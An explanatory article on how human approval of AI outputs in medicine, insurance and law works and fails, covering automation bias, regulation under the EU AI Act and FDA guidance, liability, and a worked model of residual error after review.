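# How human approval of AI outputs is tested for safety in medicine and other regulated professions

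## What an approval gate is and how it can fail

An approval gate is a step where a named person must accept, edit or reject the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it can take effect. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and banks use these gates where an AI system drafts or recommends something and a mistake could injure a patient or lose a client's case. The reviewer is usually a licensed or otherwise accountable professional. Managers tend to treat the gate as a safety measure because they assume the professional will notice when the AI is wrong. Research on pilots, hospital software and, more recently, AI drafting tools has found several reasons why people in this position miss errors.

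Policy documents often use the looser phrase "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to any system in which people take an active part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. An approval gate is one narrow case, and three other arrangements are easy to confuse with it. In retrospective review, a person checks every AI decision after it has taken effect, so a wrong one may already have done harm. In sampled review, a person checks only a share of the decisions, usually also after they have taken effect. This gives an estimate of how often the system errs but leaves most individual errors uncorrected. In monitoring with a power to intervene, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a pilot watches an autopilot.

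If the person does nothing, an approval gate holds the AI output, while monitoring lets it go ahead. A clinic that sends AI-written replies after ten minutes unless a nurse objects is using monitoring, even if its managers call it approval.

Most of the documented approval gates are in medicine. Epic, the leading seller of electronic health records in the United States, offers a tool that drafts visit notes and queues orders, such as prescriptions, for the clinician. More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI in some form, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Radiologists read screening mammograms with AI support. Insurers' medical reviewers see an AI recommendation when they decide on treatment requests, lawyers sign court filings drafted by AI, and loan officers rule on applications that a model has scored. Some outputs go through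 no approval gate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without any specialist reading the image afterward. In its main trial, with 900 participants, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

These gates differ from, say, an editor's approval of advertising copy because of the approver's position. A physician or lawyer owes a duty to a particular patient or client, signs in their own name and, unlike an AI system, holds a licence that a professional body can withdraw. Sánchez writes that a clinical judgement belongs to one identified clinician, whereas algorithmic support spreads accountability across developers, the organisations that deploy the system and the people who use it. When the clinician signs, responsibility returns to them, and for some systems the law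 adds a duty to oversee.

Physicians seem largely to accept this. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Back*, interviewed 21 physicians at a Californian academic health centre who had used AI-drafted replies to patients for at least three months. Most had no ethical objection as long as they reviewed and signed off each message. One likened this to signing off a reply written by a resident (a physician still in training), and added that when someone sends a message without vetting it, the ethical problem is "on the part of the physician, not the AI". All 21 had joined the pilot and then volunteered for an interview, so the sample probably included few sceptics. Even so, one worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click".

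### A gate for replies to patients

Drafting replies to patients is a good example because *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of the process at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies through the system.

A patient writes through the hospital's online portal. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, a set of fixed instructions. The software adds the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medication and upcoming appointments. A larger model, GPT-4, then drafts a reply. It does not receive the rest of the record, and the clinicians cannot see the prompts.

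The clinician sees the message and the draft, and can start from the draft or a blank reply but can't send the draft straight to the patient. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* covers a study whose researchers recommend the same kind of block, with the record system preventing anyone from sending an unreviewed message. Software can force a clinician to open a draft but can't ensure that they read it closely.

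Clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%) and from a blank page in the other 390. Only 227 of the 529 had at least a 10% word match between the draft and the message sent, so about a quarter of all replies contained recognisable AI wording. The median share of matching words in those 227 was 86%, which indicates light editing.

In one exchange, a patient recovering from norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft contained advice to wait until three weeks after the symptoms, when the virus would no longer be in the stool. The clinician changed the wait to four weeks after the virus, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut) and added what would follow if the value came back high. A reader comparing the two texts can see these changes but cannot tell whether the clinician thought three weeks was a mistake or merely preferred to allow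 extra time.

The hospital's audit log recorded when the clinician last viewed each message, started the reply, and sent it. When clinicians kept a good part of the draft, the median time from viewing to starting was 53 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for a blank reply. They then wrote faster, in 74 seconds compared with 88, and the total times were almost equal, at 153 and 157 seconds. The median draft in this group was 53 words long. The extra 19 seconds is about enough to read a draft of that length once, so any check against the chart must have happened earlier, during editing, or not at all, and the log doesn't show which.

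### Why reviewers miss errors

Some errors are hard for a reviewer to see. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a pilot with 31 physicians and 7,545 visit notes that an AI system drafted by listening to consultations. It sorts the errors into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (content the system made up) and bias. A physician can delete a made-up symptom because it appears in the note. *For the record*, a review of such voice tools, points out that to catch an omission, the reviewer has to recognise an absence. AI-drafted replies to patients have the same weakness. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with clinicians' own answers, using a collection of 146,000 patient-clinician conversations. They found that models without special adaptation wrote at length about diagnoses and treatments but rarely asked the patient a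 follow-up question, as TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden* reports. When a draft is fluent and looks complete, nothing in it prompts the clinician to think of the missing question.

Human checking does remove many errors. The same review of voice tools cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes made by speech recognition. But a misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of plausible fabrications and omissions.

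A reviewer who could catch an error may also defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, for example by sending a draft with the wrong dose. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Some of those patients then received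 drugs they did not need.

Looking at more information does not always prevent this. In some experiments, participants opened all the information they needed to see that the software was wrong and followed it anyway. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a clinician opened the chart is therefore weak evidence that the clinician checked anything.

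The idea came from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially in aviation. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes how autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s changed the pilot's job from flying the aircraft to supervising it. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill, and containing these problems took redesign and new training. The agency sees clinicians now making the same move from decision-maker to supervisor. The parallel is limited because instruments can measure whether an autopilot is holding its course, while a drafted letter or diagnosis often has no single correct version for the reviewer to compare it with.

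Habituation is the decline of a reviewer's scrutiny as similar, mostly correct outputs repeat. Automation bias can lead a reviewer to defer to the machine on the very first case, but habituation develops only over many cases. Hospitals had a version of this problem long before language models. Prescribing software shows so many unimportant warnings that clinicians begin to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. With AI drafts, reviewers get used to clicking "accept" after long runs of good output. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem, which they call "approval fatigue", among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly stop to ask for permission.

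A more accurate system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. The prescribing paper likewise reports that highly accurate automation raises the rate of automation bias, and that training, prompts to verify and deliberate exposure to failures had done little to counter it. GPT-4, the model in the Groningen gate, dates from 2023, and its successors make fewer mistakes. Reviewers may also be less watchful with these newer models, so whether patients end up better off has to be measured in each setting.

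Approval gates can also fail because reviewers have limited time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system and found that the software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave them more to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that at Columbia University's medical centre, replies went out 29.5% faster when clinicians used the AI draft, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool arrived. Clinicians may well have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, which would explain part of the faster figure. The researchers attributed part of the overall slowdown to the obligation to review. When an organisation adopts AI to save time and relies on careful review for safety,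 the review takes up some of the time it hoped to save.

Finally, the reviewer may no longer be able to do the task well enough to judge the AI's output. Deskilling is a loss of unassisted performance, where a professional who has worked with AI for a while becomes worse at doing the task without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As the machine does more, the operator gets less practice, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. Researchers disagree about how far this has already happened with AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight itself "degrades the overseer". Sánchez is more cautious. He found one before-and-after study of skill loss, in colonoscopy, and treats it as a signal, with limited evidence of how large or lasting the effect is. The cautious reading fits the medical evidence better, but a hospital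 that waits for proof may discover that its staff have lost skills only when the software stops working.

### Whether a person approved and whether it helped

An audit log can show whether a person approved an output, but not whether the approval made the outcome safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted replies contain a harmful error and physicians miss two thirds of them, roughly the share missed in the test summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. About 33 wrong replies would then reach patients, each under a physician's name, and the log would show 1,000 approvals. The physicians may also have changed some correct drafts into wrong ones, and the log would not distinguish those edits from the useful ones.

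To measure what approval adds, researchers have to compare the AI's output before and after review. Good trials often make a different comparison. In a Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read without AI, and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence that the combined process is better than the old one. But no group of women had their images read by the AI alone, so the trial does not show how much the radiologist added.

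Another trial in the same review did test the model alone. On written cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians were consulting the model rather than approving a finished answer, and written cases are more clear-cut than real ones. Still, the physicians had the final say over every answer and scored lower than the model did alone.

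## What the law requires of the person who approves

Most rules in medicine and health insurance require that a qualified person either be able to check an AI output or make the final decision. None of the main rules sets a minimum catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. A hospital can therefore comply with all of them without knowing whether its physicians catch any errors.

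The European Union (EU) places duties on both the maker of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. In the United States, a federal agency regulates the software, some states regulate how insurers refuse care, and medical boards and courts deal with the physician afterwards. Lawyers, accountants and banks have separate duties.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, analysed the law for hospitals and concluded that most clinical AI tools are high-risk, including software that reads scans or sorts patients by urgency. Appointment scheduling software is not. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a system's class depends on its purpose and how an organisation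 uses it, so calling a tool "just a chatbot" doesn't determine its class.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people with that job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
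- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt

A person can have these abilities without having to approve each output before it is used. A system that acts by itself while a nurse watches with a stop button could satisfy Article 14, if that arrangement suits the level of risk. The article requires prior approval only for software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. The article has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis or a prescription.

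Few statutes mention automation bias. Article 14 does, but it only requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since training and prompts to verify did little to counter the bias in the research on prescribing software described earlier. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers defer to a wrong output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include time to read, but the article sets no limit on caseload and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. IAPP reports that organisations point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but an inspector would also need to know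 whether that person has had training, how many minutes they get per case, and whether they can reject an output without asking a manager.

The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short to reveal habituation, so a hospital that wants to compare a reviewer's first month with their twelfth needs to keep logs for longer. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

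### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among these products. Most AI that helps diagnose or treat patients will probably fall under the later date. The legislators justified the delay partly on the grounds that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late.

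The same regulation largely exempts older systems. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic that installs a diagnostic system in 2027 and never changes it much could therefore use it for years without Article 14 or Article 26 applying. The exemption may end sooner for products built on language models, because their makers often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could count as a significant change.

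Until then, European hospitals have little law on human oversight of AI. The EU's medical device regulation has no oversight requirement of its own, as Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking AI medical devices largely out of the AI Act, which would have left it unclear whether any oversight duty would ever apply to them. The final law kept them in, but it allows the Commission to limit particular duties where the rules for a product already give equivalent protection.

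The Act's general duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Many hospitals may welcome the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

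### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support clinical decisions from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes "device" software, which the FDA regulates, from "non-device" software, which is exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the law. This January guidance updates a 2022 version and does not legally bind developers.

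Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a mammogram or a heart tracing. It has to work from medical information, such as test results and published guidelines, and it has to offer recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

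This is a test of the software. A physician who approves a recommendation without reading its basis has not broken the FDA's rule.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients and explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or corrupted data. One of the agency's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure from practice guidelines. It shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the guidelines and whether the record lacks any expected information. A physician with enough time could work through the same guidelines to check whether the program applied them correctly.

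Language models fit this test less well. They can produce an explanation for any recommendation, but the physician Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A reviewer can check whether the argument is sound and whether its citations exist, but this is different from reviewing the actual basis of the recommendation.

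The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review recommendations from software meant for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. A program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history and test results can avoid regulation, but the same program remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. According to the guidance, automation bias also increases when people must act urgently. Cooley notes that the 2026 version moved the discussion of this bias to the fourth criterion, making it directly relevant to whether a clinician can review a recommendation.

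The FDA is right to treat time as a condition of real review, but it considers only the urgency of the decision, not the clinician's workload. Software that makes routine recommendations would pass the FDA's test even when a physician has 60 of them to approve before the afternoon clinic and may have no more time for each than a colleague in an emergency department.

The FDA also intends not to enforce the device rules when a program gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the program meets the other criteria. One example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should then review, revise and finalise. That review is part of the reason the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for this software. A single recommendation may be harder to question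 than a list, because the reviewer sees no alternatives.

For exempt software, then, the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. Developers don't have to show that clinicians reject bad recommendations, though under the guidance they may need to do usability testing "in some cases". This is a weak safeguard, given the experiments described earlier in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

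The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the discussion paper the agency issued in August 2026. Under this approach, regulation would become stricter as a device's clinical importance and autonomy increased, and developers would put their products through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training. The discussion paper does not yet set any requirements.

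### State laws on denials by health insurers

Some states require a clinician to decide before an insurer refuses to pay for care. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, covers refusals on the ground that a treatment isn't medically necessary, including refusals of prior authorisation (the insurer's permission in advance). According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, the law's main requirements are that a medical director review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

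California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has a similar rule. An algorithm may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. States can also loosen their rules for AI, as Utah has done with a waiver.

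The Arizona requirement applies to denials, so an insurer could let software approve requests without a physician. This makes sense as a way to protect patients, because a wrong denial can leave someone without treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money.

These laws go further than the EU's Act or the FDA's guidance because they require a human decision in each case. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the physician exercised independent judgement. Knight describes how review can work at a large insurer, where an AI system may produce thousands of recommendations a day on claims, eligibility and data errors. Reviewers concentrate on the complicated ones, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The software records a name and a time, and Knight compares the resulting signature to an autopen, a machine that signs documents.

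The word "individually" in Arizona's law seems to rule out batch approval of medical denials, but it does not specify how long a review should take or what the director must look at. A director who opens the chart for a few seconds and then follows the AI could claim not to have relied "solely" on it.

Knight wants insurers to preserve the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision, because many insurers can show only that someone looked at the case. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but the advice is sensible. An auditor can use such a record to establish what the reviewer could have known. To learn whether reviewers use their own judgement, an insurer would also need a test, such as giving a sample of denied cases to a second physician who can't see the AI's recommendation.

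### Who answers for harm

State medical boards license and discipline American physicians. In April 2024, their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, published a policy on AI, which is a recommendation to the boards and not a statute. As Ashoo quotes the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm that results. Physicians must interpret the output and justify their decision even when they cannot explain how a complex system arrived at its recommendation.

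To win a lawsuit over an injury, a patient generally has to show that the physician breached a duty and that the breach caused the injury. A breach roughly means giving worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have given. In the United States, a jury often decides whether the patient has shown both.

How careful a physician can be depends partly on the hospital, because managers decide how many cases each person reviews in a shift. A physician's signature doesn't necessarily protect the hospital from a claim. American hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of physicians they employ, though many physicians work as independent contractors. In the EU, once Article 26 applies, a hospital that fails to give its reviewers training or support will be in breach, regardless of who signed the output.

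### Blame for errors the reviewer could not catch

One objection to all these rules is that they hold people responsible for errors they can't reliably prevent. As evidence, Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which junior clinicians working through simulated cases detected only 15.8% of the false statements GPT-4o had made up. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes for the patient were higher. More experienced physicians might do better.

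An April 2026 randomised trial in *NEJM AI* is more troubling for the law, because its participants had the kind of help the rules call for. The physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who saw error-prone recommendations from a language model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 90% in the control group. Neither the training nor access to standard medical resources affected automation bias. The AI Act relies partly on training, and the FDA's test relies on access to the basis of a recommendation, so both may protect patients less than legislators hoped.

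Thorough checking is also slow. A physician can quickly confirm that a cited study exists, but checking whether the AI interpreted it correctly takes longer. The physician may have to redo most of the reasoning to judge whether the conclusion suits a particular patient.

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in moving responsibility away from physicians, but they have a point. A developer can test a system on thousands of cases and find a pattern of errors, while a physician sees one case at a time.

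The main defence of holding clinicians responsible is that only they can see some errors. A developer doesn't know that this patient reacted badly to a drug last year or has stopped taking their tablets. A physician who is responsible for harm also has a reason to read the output carefully, and to refuse a tool that leaves no time to do so. The reviewer also doesn't bear all the responsibility. The AI Act will require providers to build systems that people can oversee, and hospitals to suspend systems that appear dangerous. Negligence law, at least in principle, excuses a physician who was as careful as a good colleague would have been.

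This reply works for errors that a careful reviewer with enough time would have caught. It does not justify blaming someone for an error that most of their colleagues would also have missed, and the medical boards' policy, which refers to any harm, is hard to defend in those cases. To tell the two kinds of error apart, a hospital needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors under normal working conditions. If they miss five out of six errors of a certain type, as the junior clinicians did, the hospital has little basis for calling a physician careless for missing one, and good reason to stop relying on physician approval to catch them.

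## Deciding where a gate belongs and what it must achieve

Organisations choose which AI outputs need approval, except where the law reserves a decision for a person, as Arizona does with an insurer's denial of care. A clinic can decide by listing every action its AI system could take, then asking whether staff could undo it and how much harm it would cause if it were wrong. The clinic also has to decide what the gate must achieve, because even a well-placed gate can add more errors than it removes.

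### Sorting the AI's actions

The list should contain actions rather than products. A single messaging tool might draft a reply, send it, book an appointment and order a blood test, and each action needs its own rating.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, rate actions by reversibility and impact and apply the rules in a fixed order. The software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends everything else to a person. Unlisted actions therefore wait for approval, which is the safer default. Many clinics will want a fourth option, notice with undo, in which the action takes effect at once and a named person is notified and can reverse it within a set time. This is a kind of retrospective review, so it suits only actions whose mistakes do little damage before someone notices them.

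*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* offers four tiers for rating harm. From lowest to highest, they cover administrative errors, errors that misinform patients, errors that influence a diagnosis or treatment plan, and errors that can injure someone immediately.

Reversibility is harder to rate because it changes with time. A doctor can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, but after that can only phone and hope the patient has not taken the first dose. Being able to reverse an action is only useful if someone is likely to spot the error in time. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends bringing in a person while there is still enough time to notice the problem, work out what happened and correct it. At that point the software should automatically suspend the AI's permissions, since an alert alone may not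 stop it from acting.

The table applies this to an imaginary general practice.

| Action by the AI | Can staff undo it? | Harm if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an overdue blood test to the staff task list | Yes, at any time | Low | Automatic action |
| Move a routine check-up to another day | Yes, until someone else takes the old slot | Low | Notice with undo |
| File a visit summary in the patient's record | Partly, because colleagues may act on it first | Moderate to serious | Approval in advance |
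| Answer a patient's question about a test result | No, once the patient has read it | Moderate to serious | Approval in advance |
| Renew a prescription for a blood thinner | Only until the patient takes it | Serious | Approval in advance |
| Tell a patient with new chest pain to wait for a routine appointment | No | Possibly fatal | Prohibition |

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, an article on kidney care, also lists spotting missing tests as a task that software may do automatically. An unnecessary entry on the task list wastes a few seconds of a nurse's time. A test that the AI fails to list could matter much more, so the practice should keep its existing recall system or check a sample of records by hand.

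The visit summary shows why risk ratings should apply to the action rather than the text. *From Algorithm to Bedside* sorts clinical uses of AI into green, yellow and red zones. It puts chart summaries for a clinician's own review in the green zone, where ordinary professional care is enough. Filing the same summary in the record is riskier, because a colleague may rely on it months later without seeing the original notes. The article puts drafting messages to patients in the yellow zone, where human review is mandatory, and autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage in the red zone.

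If the practice had instead let the AI draft the chest-pain advice for a nurse to approve, the nurse would have had to question the patient before judging it, and so would have done the whole task anyway. Prohibiting AI use makes sense when a mistake could be fatal and checking the output takes as long as producing it. The practice might still let the AI tell patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, because a needless trip to hospital is far less serious than a missed heart attack. Huang and Zhou likewise want AI triage in emergency departments to lean towards the more urgent category.

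### Too many gates and too few

With too few gates, the AI can do irreversible damage before anyone has checked its output. The harm from too many is less obvious, but constant requests lead to approval fatigue and leave reviewers less time for the outputs that need it.

Suppose a nurse has an hour a day to approve 120 outputs, or 30 seconds each. If 80 of them are task-list entries and appointment changes, moving those out of the gate leaves 90 seconds for each of the other 40. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the same trade-off mathematically, with every minute spent on one draft lengthening the wait for the cases behind it. In this model, the best review time rises with the risk of an error and the harm it would do, and falls to zero when a check would prevent less harm than the delay would cause.

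Waiting can hurt patients too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Following the worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, but doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. Waiting an hour for a draft to be approved does much less harm than getting no answer, so the 37% overstates the harm from a queue. Still, a clinic should count delay as a harm when it decides whether to add a gate.

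### Two standards of success

A manager could call a gate successful if the reviewed result is better than the AI's alone. A more modest standard is that the reviewed result should be no worse than the professional's alone. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) set out both standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, after an experiment with heart sounds.

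Comparing physician review of AI output with the physician alone and with the AI alone can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a physician working alone gets 10% of cases wrong, the AI alone gets 4% wrong, and the physician reviewing the AI's output gets 6% wrong. Patients are better off than with the physician alone, but they would do better still if the physician stopped reviewing. With a worse AI, the conclusions can reverse. If the AI alone gets 20% wrong and review cuts this to 14%, the reviewer removes many errors, but patients would be safer if the physician worked without the AI and got 10% wrong.

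Research on people working with AI suggests that the first kind of conflict is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An arrangement must at least match the better of the two to meet both standards, so the average arrangement failed at least one.

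These averages are a rough guide to how any particular gate will perform, because results varied widely between experiments and the studies covered many ways of working with AI besides approving its output. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of them cannot show whether the human improved on the AI.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. An earlier analysis by the same three researchers covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results: when the human was stronger, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone, but when the AI was stronger, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. As AI systems overtake professionals at a task, reviewers will probably find it easier to match their own unaided work and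 harder to improve on the AI's.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. But the physicians were consulting a chatbot and writing their own plans, and someone approving a finished draft might delete less.

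The two standards suit different decisions. A clinic deciding whether to use AI for a task should compare the reviewed result with that of the professional working alone. If patients do worse with the reviewed AI, the clinic should stop using it for that task, however many errors the reviewers catch. To find out whether the gate improves results, the clinic has to compare the reviewed result with that of the AI alone. If the reviewed result is no better, the clinic should redesign the gate or, unless the law requires it, remove it.

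### Calculating the residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of cases still wrong after review. It depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the AI's error rate
- *c*, the catch rate
- *f*, the false-override rate, meaning the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones

The AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the reviewer misses a share (1 − *c*) of these, which leaves *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases wrong. The AI gets the other (1 − *e*) right, but the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The residual error rate *E* is the sum:

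*E* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The gate beats the AI alone only if *E* is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. This means the reviewer has to correct more outputs than they spoil.

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 outputs from a weaker and a stronger AI if a reviewer caught 60% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
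|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong after review | 39 (3.9%) | about 24 (2.4%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With the weaker AI, review reduces errors by about a fifth. With the stronger one, it more than doubles them, because there are few errors to catch and 990 correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change. Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when *e* equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is about 3.2%.

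Some published models leave out false overrides. For example, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy of the final output as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the chance that the reviewer detects and corrects an error. Review can never make the output worse in such a model, so a manager who relies on the model will overestimate the gate's benefit.

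Real false-override rates may be well above 2%. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. With *f* at 16% and a catch rate of 60%, a gate would help only if the AI were wrong more than 21% of the time. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They rejected the AI's answer in 104 cases and were right in only 33. In the other 71, they either overruled a correct answer or replaced one mistake with another. In both studies the AI advised the clinicians. People who only have to approve an output may change it less often, which would lower *f* and probably *c*.

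The two rates tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. In such tasks, people who become more suspicious usually catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer in the example to be stricter, and this raises *c* from 60% to 80% and *f* from 2% to 4%. With the weaker AI, the residual error rate rises from 3.9% to 4.8%, even though the reviewer catches more errors.

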